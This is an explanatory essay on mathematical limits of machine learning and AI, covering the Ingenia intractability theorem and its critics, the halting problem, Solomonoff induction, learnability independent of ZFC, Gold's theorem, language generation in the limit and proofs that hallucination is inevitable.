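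The proof depends on the limit on program size, because the second case excludes only programs of up to k bits. A longer program might still predict y well, so if M could return one, beating chance would no longer show that the first case holds, and step 4 would fail. Hirahara places his result between "proper" learning, in which the answer must come from a prescribed class, and "improper" learning, in which it need not. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a learner whose program can be much larger than the smallest one that works, although engineers often build such programs.

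### From the theorem to a forecast

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without having an efficient procedure for producing it, and that their theorem rules out any such procedure. They conclude that existing systems must fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard and must be wrong in "exponentially many situations". If a system seems very human-like, they say, its testers haven't been critical enough.

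They extend this to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each can deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers can't get round the theorem by building a mind in pieces, because fast methods for making the pieces and joining them would together be a fast method for making the whole.

Van Rooij has not always put the claim this strongly. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reported on a talk she gave several months before the journal published the paper. According to this report, the theorem showed that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", a qualification missing from the paper's abstract. In the Dutch trade publication Computable, she called creating human-level general AI "impossible", which is stronger than "intractable". An intractable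 problem can be solvable at small sizes, and the theorem doesn't give the size at which human behaviour would become too hard.

### Whose behaviour?

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof fails at step 2. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, published his reply in 2026.

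The method M was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but step 2 gives it examples of anything. For instance, x might be an encrypted message and y one bit of the original. A method that had learned how people talk, cook and argue might fail to break codes, and this would not contradict anything, because Dr. Ingenia never needed it to do so.

The confusion arises because 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal description but can be any distribution in the formal problem. Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix requires M to work "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof can be valid, but AI-by-Learning then means learning arbitrary functions from examples. The theorem would show only that some functions can't be learned efficiently, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

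The low standard for success exposes the same gap. Suppose 𝒟 is human behaviour, and a shrug is a plausible human response in one situation out of 100. A random string of movements would be plausible far less often, perhaps in one situation out of a million. A program that always shrugs would then beat chance by a wide margin without learning anything. So AI-by-Learning as defined is trivially easy for human behaviour, and intractable only if 𝒟 can be anything. The shrugging program also disproves the claim that every existing system must fall below Dr. Ingenia's standard.

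Guerzhoy also argues by *reductio ad absurdum* that the proof must be wrong because the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. If one replaces "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" (a large collection of labelled photographs) throughout the proof, the mathematics stays the same, and the conclusion is that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But neural networks had learned to do it by 2012.

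Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that ImageNet is a narrow task, whereas human cognition is general. They draw a similar contrast between human thought and chess, which has a fixed board and a few pieces. But no step of their proof uses the generality of human cognition, so supporting this reply would take a different proof. They could also reply that ImageNet has a fixed size, while intractability concerns problems whose size can grow. That is true, but the situations a person meets in a lifetime are also limited in size.

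### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy doesn't rule out a better proof, but he thinks any attempt would face serious obstacles. The proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Calling human behaviour "almost" arbitrary isn't enough, because it is highly structured. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, so a learner can exclude most conceivable distributions of moves in advance.

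One could instead look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues mention, as a possible starting point, that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If the data contained the inputs and outputs of arbitrary computations, some of those computations would be unlearnable.

Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary computations. Most of their computations may be well-known methods or close variants, and a learner might find computer code for these in its training data. People also have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate results. Learning may become much easier if the data include these notes, as it does for hidden parity, and the task may become unnatural if the data omit them. No learner can predict messages that someone encrypts with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once, but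 no person can either. A repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters for intelligence.

A valid proof would also have to address the possibility that the right inductive bias makes the search feasible. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find a suitable bias for general AI, but points out that nobody has proved they won't. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable.

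The paper's advice to psychologists doesn't depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues observe that different programs can produce the same behaviour. For example, a correctly sorted list doesn't show which sorting method produced it. Even an AI that behaved exactly like a person would therefore not show how people think. This problem of identifiability would remain even if human behaviour were easy to learn.

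### The argument from human existence

People have general intelligence, so some physical process can produce it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses this fact to argue against claims that human-level language is intractable for machines. Suppose that a physical process on Earth produced human beings, and that producing beings with human-level language is intractable if P and NP differ. Then either P equals NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The second option is somewhat less strange given that only a planet where the event happened would have anyone to observe it. Guerzhoy still finds it easier to believe that P equals NP, although few experts believe that it does.

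A third possibility is that evolution solved one manageable case of a problem that is intractable in general. Solving one case doesn't make the whole problem tractable, just as finding a way to colour one particular network with three colours doesn't prove that P equals NP. This would be consistent with both P ≠ NP and the formal Ingenia Theorem, but it would also mean that intractability in general doesn't prevent success in the case people care about.

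The argument also assumes that a program can do whatever a physical process can. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) dispute this in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They criticise the use of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer can simulate any physical process. In their view, humans are complex systems, and no model that people can make, with or without computers, will capture human behaviour. If so, human existence shows only that biology can produce general intelligence. Van Rooij's objection is different, since her theorem assumes that a suitable program exists. Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why an intelligent machine would require such a model, since people manage in the same unpredictable world without one.

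Even if a program could repeat what evolution did, it might need far too much computation. Evolution worked on enormous numbers of organisms for billions of years, in a real environment that nobody had to simulate. It also had no examples of human behaviour to learn from, so it didn't solve Dr. Ingenia's problem. Evolution must have kept partial improvements and built on them, because blind search could not have succeeded. With 10⁴⁰ trials, a blind search could try every combination of only about 133 yes-or-no choices, whereas the human genome has some three billion letters of four kinds, equivalent to about six billion such choices. Building on partial improvements is possible only if they help, which they don't with hidden parity.

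A child's situation is closer to Dr. Ingenia's. A child takes about 20 years to learn, from very imperfect data, to behave as people do. The child begins with a brain whose structure took evolution billions of years to produce, so the 20 years are only a small part of the total time. This matters a great deal to an engineer, who has to get that starting structure from somewhere, but it doesn't help van Rooij's claim. The theorem is supposed to cover every possible learning method, including one that starts with the structure of a newborn's brain. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, such a method exists and takes about 20 years.

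A better objection is that children don't learn only from examples. They also ask questions, try things out and are corrected by adults, and choosing the questions can make an intractable learning problem easy. Dr. Ingenia only draws samples of behaviour, and children's learning doesn't show that these are enough. But real engineers, like children, aren't limited to samples.

We do not know whether engineers can find a starting structure as good as a child's. The genome that helps build a child's brain would fit into less than 800 megabytes, so the inherited part of that structure may have a fairly short description. But a short description can still be very hard to find, just as a secret key of only 128 bits is very hard to guess. Engineers have some advantages over evolution because they can study brains, test designs deliberately and learn from what people have written. Neither the Ingenia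 Theorem nor the existence of children shows how much those advantages help.

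## Questions that no program can answer

Even with unlimited time, no program can solve the halting problem, Alan Turing's 1936 example of an uncomputable problem. Finding a 128-bit secret key is different, because a program with enough time could try every possible key.

### Turing's proof

Some programs stop, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever. A program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if such a number exists. Goldbach's conjecture is that none exists, but nobody has proved it. A halting tester would take the text of any program and an input, and report correctly whether the program stops on that input.

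Turing's argument shows that no program can do this.

1. Suppose that a halting tester T exists. It always gives an answer, and the answer is always right.
2. Use T to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs T to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text. If T's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If T's answer is "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If T's answer about this case is "stops", D loops forever. If T's answer is "runs forever", D stops. T is wrong either way, so it is not a halting tester.

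The proof applies to any T, however it was made. A neural network trained on a trillion correctly labelled programs is itself a program, made up of its weights and the code that runs them, so the same construction produces a D that it gets wrong. Retraining the network with D in its training data would create a new T, for which the construction would produce a new D. Therefore no learner can become a correct halting test for all programs, whatever its data or inductive bias.

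A table of the right answers would be enough for any finite list of programs, but no single program can cover every case.

No program can answer every case of many other questions about programs. Rice's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy describe as a generalisation of Turing's result, covers almost any question about what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a zero. They also list the result that no program can determine, for every learning algorithm and data set, whether the algorithm will always underfit the data (fail to capture the pattern in them), even with unlimited training time.

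### What a tester can still do

Running a program is enough to confirm that it stops, if it does, but not that it runs forever, because a program that is still running might stop later.

A program that tests whether other programs halt can avoid all mistakes if it may answer "unknown". It can still recognise many loops that end and many that never do. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished determining whether each of the nearly 17 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols halts when started on a blank tape. The question remains open for some machines with six states because their behaviour depends on unsolved problems about numbers.

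Turing's construction still produces a program that a tester T cannot classify, even if T may answer "unknown". The program, D, runs T on D's own code, loops forever if T answers "stops", and stops after any other answer. If T is never wrong, it can't answer "stops", because D would then loop, or "runs forever", because D would then stop. T must therefore answer "unknown", and D stops. Anyone who knows that T is never wrong can work out that D stops, although T can't give that answer.

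Another kind of tester first outputs "runs forever" and switches to "stops" if the program stops. It ends up with the right output for every program, after at most one change. But while the output is "runs forever", there is no general way to tell whether it is final.

Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A program with 30 bits of memory and no further input can be in only about a billion different states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. The same reasoning applies to a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, but the number of states is 2 to the power of 64 billion. For real computers, the halting problem is therefore computable in principle but intractable in practice.

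### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff designed a method for predicting any sequence of bits. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of getting that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write the total weight for data x as

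M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit. One has 10 bits and repeats 01 forever. The other has 20 bits and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives the next bit a 99.9 per cent chance of being 0. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program no longer fits, and the predictor uses only the longer one.

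This weighting is an inductive bias towards short programs, so the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out a guarantee. Suppose a program of K bits produces the whole sequence. That program always fits the data, so M never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. Each time the predictor predicts the wrong bit, it gave the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so M falls by at least half. This can happen at most K times. A program of 1,000 bits could produce trillions of bits of data, and the predictor would get no more than 1,000 of them wrong.

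A similar guarantee covers sources that involve chance, provided that some program can compute their probabilities. Let μₜ be the true probability that bit number t is 1, given the earlier bits, and let Mₜ be the predictor's estimate. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

Σₜ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ K (ln 2)/2,

where E stands for the average over the possible data and K is now the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. If K is 1,000, the right-hand side is about 347. The predictor is therefore off by more than 0.1 fewer than 35,000 times on average, however long the sequence continues. Leike and Hutter also cite a bound on wrong guesses. If someone who knew the true probabilities would make E errors, the predictor makes E + O(√E) on average, so a hundredfold increase in unavoidable errors allows only about ten times as many extra ones.

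No program can compute this predictor exactly. If one could, a second program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. If the second program has length K, M must stay at or above 2⁻ᴷ. But M at least halves with every bit, so after K + 1 bits it is below 2⁻ᴷ, which is a contradiction.

The same trick works against every predictor that is a program. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate a sequence on which the predictor's guess is wrong every time. Solomonoff's predictor would make only a limited number of errors on that sequence. It learns every computable pattern from relatively little data, but the proof that it can't run on a computer also shows that no program can match its guarantee.

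### Approximating the ideal

A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight once its output begins with x. But nobody can tell in general how far the total still is from M(x). A short program might run for a century before it outputs x, and ruling this out for every program would require a halting tester.

Leike and Hutter call a quantity limit computable if some program produces a series of provisional answers that approach the right one. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest answer, as with the halting tester that revises its answer. They argue that an ideal must be at least limit computable to be useful. Solomonoff's predictions meet this standard, but removing the programs whose output ends after finitely many bits can produce a version that does not.

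Marcus Hutter extended the predictor to an agent called AIXI, which chooses actions to get as much reward as possible. Leike and Hutter had earlier shown that AIXI is limit computable if its actions only have to be nearly optimal. But even with unlimited computation, AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias of its starting weights, so it may never learn to act well in some environments. Leike and Hutter describe a different agent that explores more, eventually does well on average in any computable environment, and is limit computable.

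None of these results establishes how long a good approximation takes to compute. Practical versions consider far fewer programs. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues built an agent whose models predict from recent observations alone, and it learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man. This restriction made it possible to run the agent on a real computer, but the guarantee for all computable sources no longer applied.

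### A learning problem that the axioms leave open

Turing's theorem and the proof about M concern what programs can do. In *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) prove that the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, do not settle whether any learning rule, computable or not, exists for a certain task. A journal version published in 2019 attracted wide attention.

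In the task called EMX ("estimating the maximum"), a website's owner wants to choose the advertisement that will interest the most visitors, but sees only a random sample of them. In the troublesome version, each visitor is a point between 0 and 1, and only finitely many points ever occur. The learner must name a finite set of points that accounts for at least two thirds of future visits. It must succeed at least two thirds of the time, using the same sample size for every possible distribution of visitors.

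A sample of 17 reveals almost none of a million equally likely points, but if the visitors were whole numbers, a sample of three would be enough. The learner could name every number up to the largest in the sample, and the chance of covering less than two thirds of visits would be under (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent.

Ben-David and colleagues translate the task into a game. Alice gets a finite set of points and sends a few of them to Bob, who must reply with a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. If the points are whole numbers, Alice can send the largest, and Bob can reply with every whole number up to it. Alice can always succeed by sending at most k points exactly when there are fewer than ℵₖ possible points, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ is the next larger infinite size, and so on.

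The continuum hypothesis states that there are exactly ℵ₁ points between 0 and 1. If it is true, Alice needs only two:

1. Mathematicians can then arrange the points in an order in which the predecessors of each point can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alice and Bob agree on such an order, and on a numbering for each point, in advance.
2. Alice sends x, the last of her points in this order. All her other points are predecessors of x, and she also sends the one with the highest number.
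3. Bob replies with x and every predecessor of x up to that number.

A learner can apply Bob's strategy to every pair in a sample of 17 and name all the points in his replies. If an 18th visitor arrived, Alice could reduce all 18 points to two, and Bob's reply to those two would contain the newcomer. The learner has already named every point in that reply unless the newcomer is one of the two, and the chance of that is 2/18, or 1/9. On average, then, the learner misses at most a ninth of future visits, so the chance that it misses more than a third of them is at most one in three.

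If there are ℵ₂ points between 0 and 1, Alice needs three, and a larger sample is enough to learn the task. No learner exists if the number of points exceeds ℵₖ for every whole number k. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that which of these is true cannot be determined from ZFC. Reyzin writes in *Unprovability comes to machine learning* that the task is learnable if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true, but the exact condition is weaker, because the task is also learnable with ℵ₂ points, when the hypothesis is false.

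Turing showed that no program can correctly answer every question in a certain family, whereas the EMX result concerns a single question that can be neither proved nor disproved from the ZFC axioms. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, calls the EMX result "independent" and reserves "undecidable" for questions that no Turing machine can answer.

### Would any machine meet this problem?

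The learner that exists under the continuum hypothesis uses an order that nobody can write down. In *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, Hart (2019) therefore considers only "Borel measurable" rules, a very broad class that contains practically every function with an explicit description. He proves that no such learner exists, and suggests that the paper's title should have been "EMX-learning is impossible".

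The simplest case of his argument concerns rules that vary smoothly. Suppose Alice gets three points and sends two to Bob. If small movements of the points never change her choice abruptly, she must always leave out the one in the same position, such as the largest. But infinitely many third points could go with the same two, and Bob's finite reply can't contain them all.

Hart also points out that the original advertising problem doesn't need all the points between 0 and 1. Fractions would be enough, and because they can be numbered, Alice could send just one. A computer that stores each point in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ points, so the learner could name them all. That answer is correct but useless for choosing an advertisement, which suggests that the task is a poor model of the practical problem.

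Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their case may not arise in practice, but they take it as a warning about the definition of learnability, under which any function counts as a learner. Hart's result supports this warning, because the uncertainty disappears once the definition excludes arbitrary functions.

Later work found the same dependence on set theory in other learning problems. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) considers a learner that sees only positive examples, as when medical records list confirmed cases but don't certify that anyone is healthy. In its example, each candidate answer is either a single point or a huge set A plus one extra point from an endless list b₁, b₂, b₃, and so on. A learner that has seen several different members of A can rule out the single points, but it has to guess the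 extra point. If it picks at random from 100 of them, it picks any particular wrong one only 1 per cent of the time, so a randomised learner succeeds. If A has a certain enormous size, whether a learner without random choices can succeed depends on the axioms of set theory. This dependence never arises when one can number all the possible inputs, as one can with everything a computer stores.

### Do people escape these limits?

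Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 states that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Turing's result implies a closely related one: if a system proves no false statements of the form "program P runs forever", it must leave some true ones unproved. If it proved them all, one could build a halting tester by running P while searching through all possible proofs, since either P would stop or a proof would turn up. No such tester can exist.

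In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher Lucas (1961) argues from Gödel's theorem that the mind is not a machine. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system, so there is a statement that it cannot produce but "which we can see to be true". Adding that statement to the machine's rules creates a new machine, which has another statement it cannot produce. Turing had already replied to this kind of argument in 1950 that it is a "petty triumph" over one machine at a time, and that people make mistakes too. Lucas answers that the issue is whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better, so a proposed model of a mind is wrong if the mind can do even one thing that the model cannot.

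The tester that may answer "unknown" is a small example of this contest. A person who knows that T is never wrong can tell that D stops, while T cannot report it. The person's advantage comes entirely from knowing that T is reliable. If T has a hidden fault and answers "stops", D runs forever and the person is wrong. A second program with the same information would reach the same conclusion as the person, and it could also run D.

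Rucker (2020) considers Hilary Putnam's objection the best reply to Lucas's argument. Gödel's theorem shows only that a system's Gödel statement is true if the system is consistent. To assert the statement itself, a person must know that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas concedes that there is "no absolute proof" that the machine is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports his defence that human contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them. This may describe people fairly, but correcting known mistakes does not prove that no others remain.

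The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later tried to strengthen the argument. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, is then also sound, so I can see that its Gödel statement is true. But F′ now describes my reasoning and cannot prove that statement, which is a contradiction, so no such F exists. David Chalmers objects to the premise that I know my own reasoning to be sound. Drew McDermott points out that mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years before anyone found the error. Penrose replies that only "unassailable" truths count, not correctable mistakes, but McDermott finds "unassailable" too vague to support a proof.

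Paul Benacerraf suggests that people might be machines whose rules are too complicated for them to know, in which case they could never identify their own Gödel statement. Lucas suggests that other mathematicians and computers could help find it. C. H. Whiteley responds to Lucas's argument with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which Lucas can't assert without contradicting himself, though everyone else can see that it is true. So people, like machines, can be unable to assert a truth that others can see.

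Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture: either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski (2020) rejects both Lucas's and Penrose's arguments but accepts that, as a consequence of Gödel's theorems, we cannot prove our own consistency. Even if Lucas were right that a mind can outdo any given machine on one statement, that would not mean people can solve the halting problem. For example, mathematicians still don't know whether a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, would ever stop.

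## Learning a language from examples, and avoiding false statements

Mathematical limits on learning have also been part of a debate about how children learn to speak. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out a language from correct sentences alone, without anyone pointing out incorrect ones.

### Gold's theorem

Gold defined a language as a set of strings. A text for a language is an endless sequence of its strings, in any order and with any repetitions, in which every string appears at least once. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess, even if it cannot detect that it has reached that point.

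A learner that always guesses English will identify English, so the problem is interesting only when one learner must be able to identify any language in a class. Let L₁ be {a}, L₂ be {a, aa}, L₃ be {a, aa, aaa}, and so on. A learner can identify any of these by guessing the smallest one that contains every string it has seen. If the longest string it has seen is aaa, it guesses L₃.

If we add one more candidate, L∞, which contains every string of a's, then no learner can identify every language in the class. An adversary can defeat any learner as follows.

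1. The adversary presents a again and again until the learner guesses L₁. If the learner never does, it fails on L₁, since this is a text for L₁.
2. Once the learner guesses L₁, the adversary adds aa and keeps presenting a and aa until the learner guesses L₂. If the learner never does, it fails on L₂.
3. The adversary then adds aaa, and continues in the same way.

If the learner gets through every stage, the adversary eventually presents every string of a's, so the language is L∞. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often, so it has not identified L∞. A learner could avoid this by switching to L∞ once it has seen 1,000 different strings, but then it would fail on L₁₀₀₀.

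The proof covers every rule for turning examples into guesses, including rules that no program could carry out. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles note in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (2007) that Gold's result applies to any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The languages that finite-state machines can recognise form such a class.

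Corrections would remove the obstacle. A learner that is also told which strings are not in the language can guess L∞ until some string of a's is excluded, and after that guess the smallest language that fits the examples.

### When identification is possible

In 1980 Dana Angluin used telltales to work out which classes of languages a learner can identify. A telltale for a language L is a finite set of strings from L that no smaller language in the class contains in full. A smaller language is one that lacks some of L's strings and has no strings outside L. Once every string in the telltale has appeared, the learner can guess L without the risk that the true language is a smaller one.

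The string aaa is a telltale for L₃, because L₁ and L₂ don't contain it. L∞ has no telltale, because any finite set of its strings has a longest string, and if that string has 50 letters, L₅₀ contains the whole set.

A learner can identify a class if and only if every language in it has a telltale. If the learner has to be a program, some program must also be able to list the strings in each telltale.

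A small change to a class of languages can determine whether a learner can identify them all. Angluin studied patterns made of letters and groups of letters that a speaker may repeat. If every group must appear at least once, any given string fits only finitely many of the languages, and a learner can identify them all. If the speaker may also leave groups out, no learner can identify them all when the alphabet has two letters, according to Lange and colleagues' survey.

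### The debate on innate grammar

Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem as support for the view that children are born with knowledge of what human languages can be like. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) reconstructs the argument as follows. Nobody tells children which sentences are wrong. If children could consider any language, their candidates would include a class like Gold's, which no learner can identify. But children do learn to speak, so something must limit the languages they consider. They need this limit early in life, and it seems too complicated to have been learned, so it must be innate.

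The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that children can notice what adults never say. A child who expects a certain kind of sentence and never hears it has some evidence that it is ungrammatical. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem covers learners who reason this way too. The adversary can hold back aaaa until the learner concludes that it is not in the language, and then present it. The proof also covers learners with any inductive bias, though other critics claimed that Gold's learner had none. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages overlap, however simple each one is, though some critics attributed it to the complexity of human grammar.

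Johnson rejects the argument for a different reason: it uses "learn" in two senses. Gold's learner must succeed on every text, including any designed to mislead it. It must arrive at exactly the right language, but it has no time limit. A child only has to learn from normal speech, and the child's language only has to be close to other people's. But the child must learn it within a few years, or about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate Johnson cites.

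Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which causes no trouble for actual calculators. Nobody has shown that children meet Gold's standard, so there is no need to explain how they do it. This removes one argument for innate grammar, though it doesn't show that grammar is learned. Children presumably need some inductive bias, but Gold's theorem doesn't settle whether that bias is innate or specific to language.

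### Generating sentences without identifying the language

A speaker can produce correct sentences without a complete description of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's adversary but changed the learner's task. After each example, the learner must produce a string that the adversary has not yet shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings belong to the language. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages (meaning its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

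Sets of integers can stand in for languages. Suppose the candidates are "all integers from −1 upwards", "all integers from −2 upwards" and so on, together with "all integers". No learner can identify the target, for the same reason as with the strings of a's. But generating new members of the target is easy, because any integer larger than all the examples belongs to every candidate that fits them.

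Usually no such safe choice exists. A learner that generates from the first candidate on the list containing all the examples may produce invalid strings forever. This can happen when the candidate contains the whole target plus some extra strings, because no example will ever contradict it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore prefer smaller candidates. At step t, their method works like this:

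1. Take the first t candidates on the list and discard any that lack one of the examples.
2. Call a remaining candidate critical if every remaining candidate before it on the list contains all its strings.
3. Choose the last critical candidate and produce a string from it that the adversary has not shown.

For example, let candidate n be the positive multiples of n. The target is the even numbers, and the adversary begins with 12, 24, 36 and so on. At step 1 the learner considers only candidate 1, which contains all positive whole numbers, and mistakenly produces 1. From step 2 it generates even numbers. The multiples of 3 also fit the examples, but they aren't critical because some are odd. At step 12 the multiples of 12 become critical, and the learner switches to them. Its output is now narrower but still valid. When the adversary shows 10, the learner goes back to the even numbers.

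The method works because only finitely many candidates come before the target on the list. If an earlier candidate doesn't contain the whole target, it lacks some string that the adversary must eventually show, and the learner then discards that candidate. Once all such candidates are gone, the target is critical and remains so. Any critical candidate further down the list lies inside the target. The learner therefore chooses either the target or a part of it, and both are safe.

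Checking whether one infinite set contains another may be impossible for any program. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's full algorithm compares candidates only up to a limit that grows over time, so it just needs to test whether a given string belongs to a given candidate.

The theorem assumes that the target is on the list and that every example is valid. It sets no limit on how many mistakes the learner makes before it stops making them, and the learner can't tell when it has stopped. For a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the learner can generate valid strings forever after a number of examples that can be fixed in advance. Identification has no such guarantee, even with two candidates. If one contains all strings and the other only those of even length, an adversary can keep the learner from telling which is the target by showing only even-length strings for as long as it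 likes.

### Validity and breadth

A generator whose output is always valid can still cover very little of its language. Suppose the target is all positive whole numbers, but the list also includes every set made up of the powers of ten and finitely many other numbers. One of these sets will always fit the examples seen so far. A generator that chooses it will produce powers of ten, which are valid, and hardly anything else. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs, and ask whether a generator has to give up breadth to be valid.

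*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that avoiding false statements usually requires giving up breadth, if breadth means being able to produce the whole language. The result covers a large family of language models, as *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) notes.

An example with the integers shows why. Suppose the set of numbers the generator might produce, its range, must eventually equal the target. The adversary shows numbers from −1 upwards until the range is all the integers from −1 upwards, then adds −2 and waits for the range to include it too, and so on. If the range never matches at some stage, the generator fails on that stage's target. Otherwise the adversary eventually shows every integer, while the range keeps changing. This is Gold's argument again, so full breadth is as hard as identification in this example.

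A generator can still cover a substantial part of its language. Lower density measures this coverage by putting the language's strings in a fixed order and tracking the share of the first n that the generator eventually produces, as n grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has a lower density of zero on some lists. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) found an algorithm whose lower density is always positive. It guarantees at least 1/8, according to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026). *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that later work raised this guarantee to 1/2, the best possible value.

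The limit of 1/2 arises mainly because the generator and the adversary take turns, and has little to do with uncertainty about the language. A string counts only if the generator produces it before the adversary shows it, so even a generator that knew the language from the start could miss about half of the strings. If the generator may produce ten strings per turn, the limit rises to 10/11.

A generator can have high density and still leave large gaps. For example, it might produce every whole number except a block of 10 numbers starting at 10¹⁰, a block of 11 starting at 10¹¹, and so on. Its density is 1, but the stretches where it produces nothing keep getting longer. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, require good coverage in every sufficiently large stretch. For some lists, no generator that becomes valid can guarantee any coverage above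 zero by this measure. For others, the best guarantee is 1/2, and the paper constructs lists for every value in between.

Language models represent text as points in a space with many dimensions, so a stretch of numbers corresponds to a region of that space, such as a topic or a style. Kleinberg and Wei show that in two or more dimensions, giving one possible target the best coverage can require giving another worse coverage, so a generator's designer has to decide which targets matter most.

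Another way to relax the task is to let the generator keep making some mistakes. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every density and every rate of error, there is a class of languages that a generator can handle at those levels but not at any stricter ones. These results concern guarantees against an adversary over unlimited time, so they don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong.

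### A proof that hallucination is inevitable

If the "language" is the set of true statements, an invalid string is a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement. A generator that chooses what to state can avoid hallucinating by sticking to safe truths, but a chatbot's users choose the questions it is asked.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that no training can eliminate hallucination. It assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f that some program can compute. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, the model answers at least one question incorrectly.

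Their proof lists all the models in some family, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and lists all the questions. It then defines f to disagree with model 0 on question 0, with model 1 on question 1, and so on.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer, f | no | yes | no |

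Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. The list can include all models that run in polynomial time, so every language model in use gets at least one answer wrong for the same f. If f instead disagrees on each question with all the models listed up to that point, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but it constructs the truth to contradict the models, much as Turing's halting proof constructs a program to contradict a tester. It shows that no model can answer every computable question, whatever the facts turn out to be. It doesn't show that a model must make mistakes on any particular subject. For example, a short table can give the capital of every country without error.

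Xu and colleagues' result about infinitely many errors does not rule out that hallucination might be negligible, though they present it as a reply to that suggestion. Errors on infinitely many questions can still be rare. Suppose that users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first twenty questions correctly and every later one incorrectly will make a mistake less than once in a million questions asked. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply, makes the same distinction in its title.

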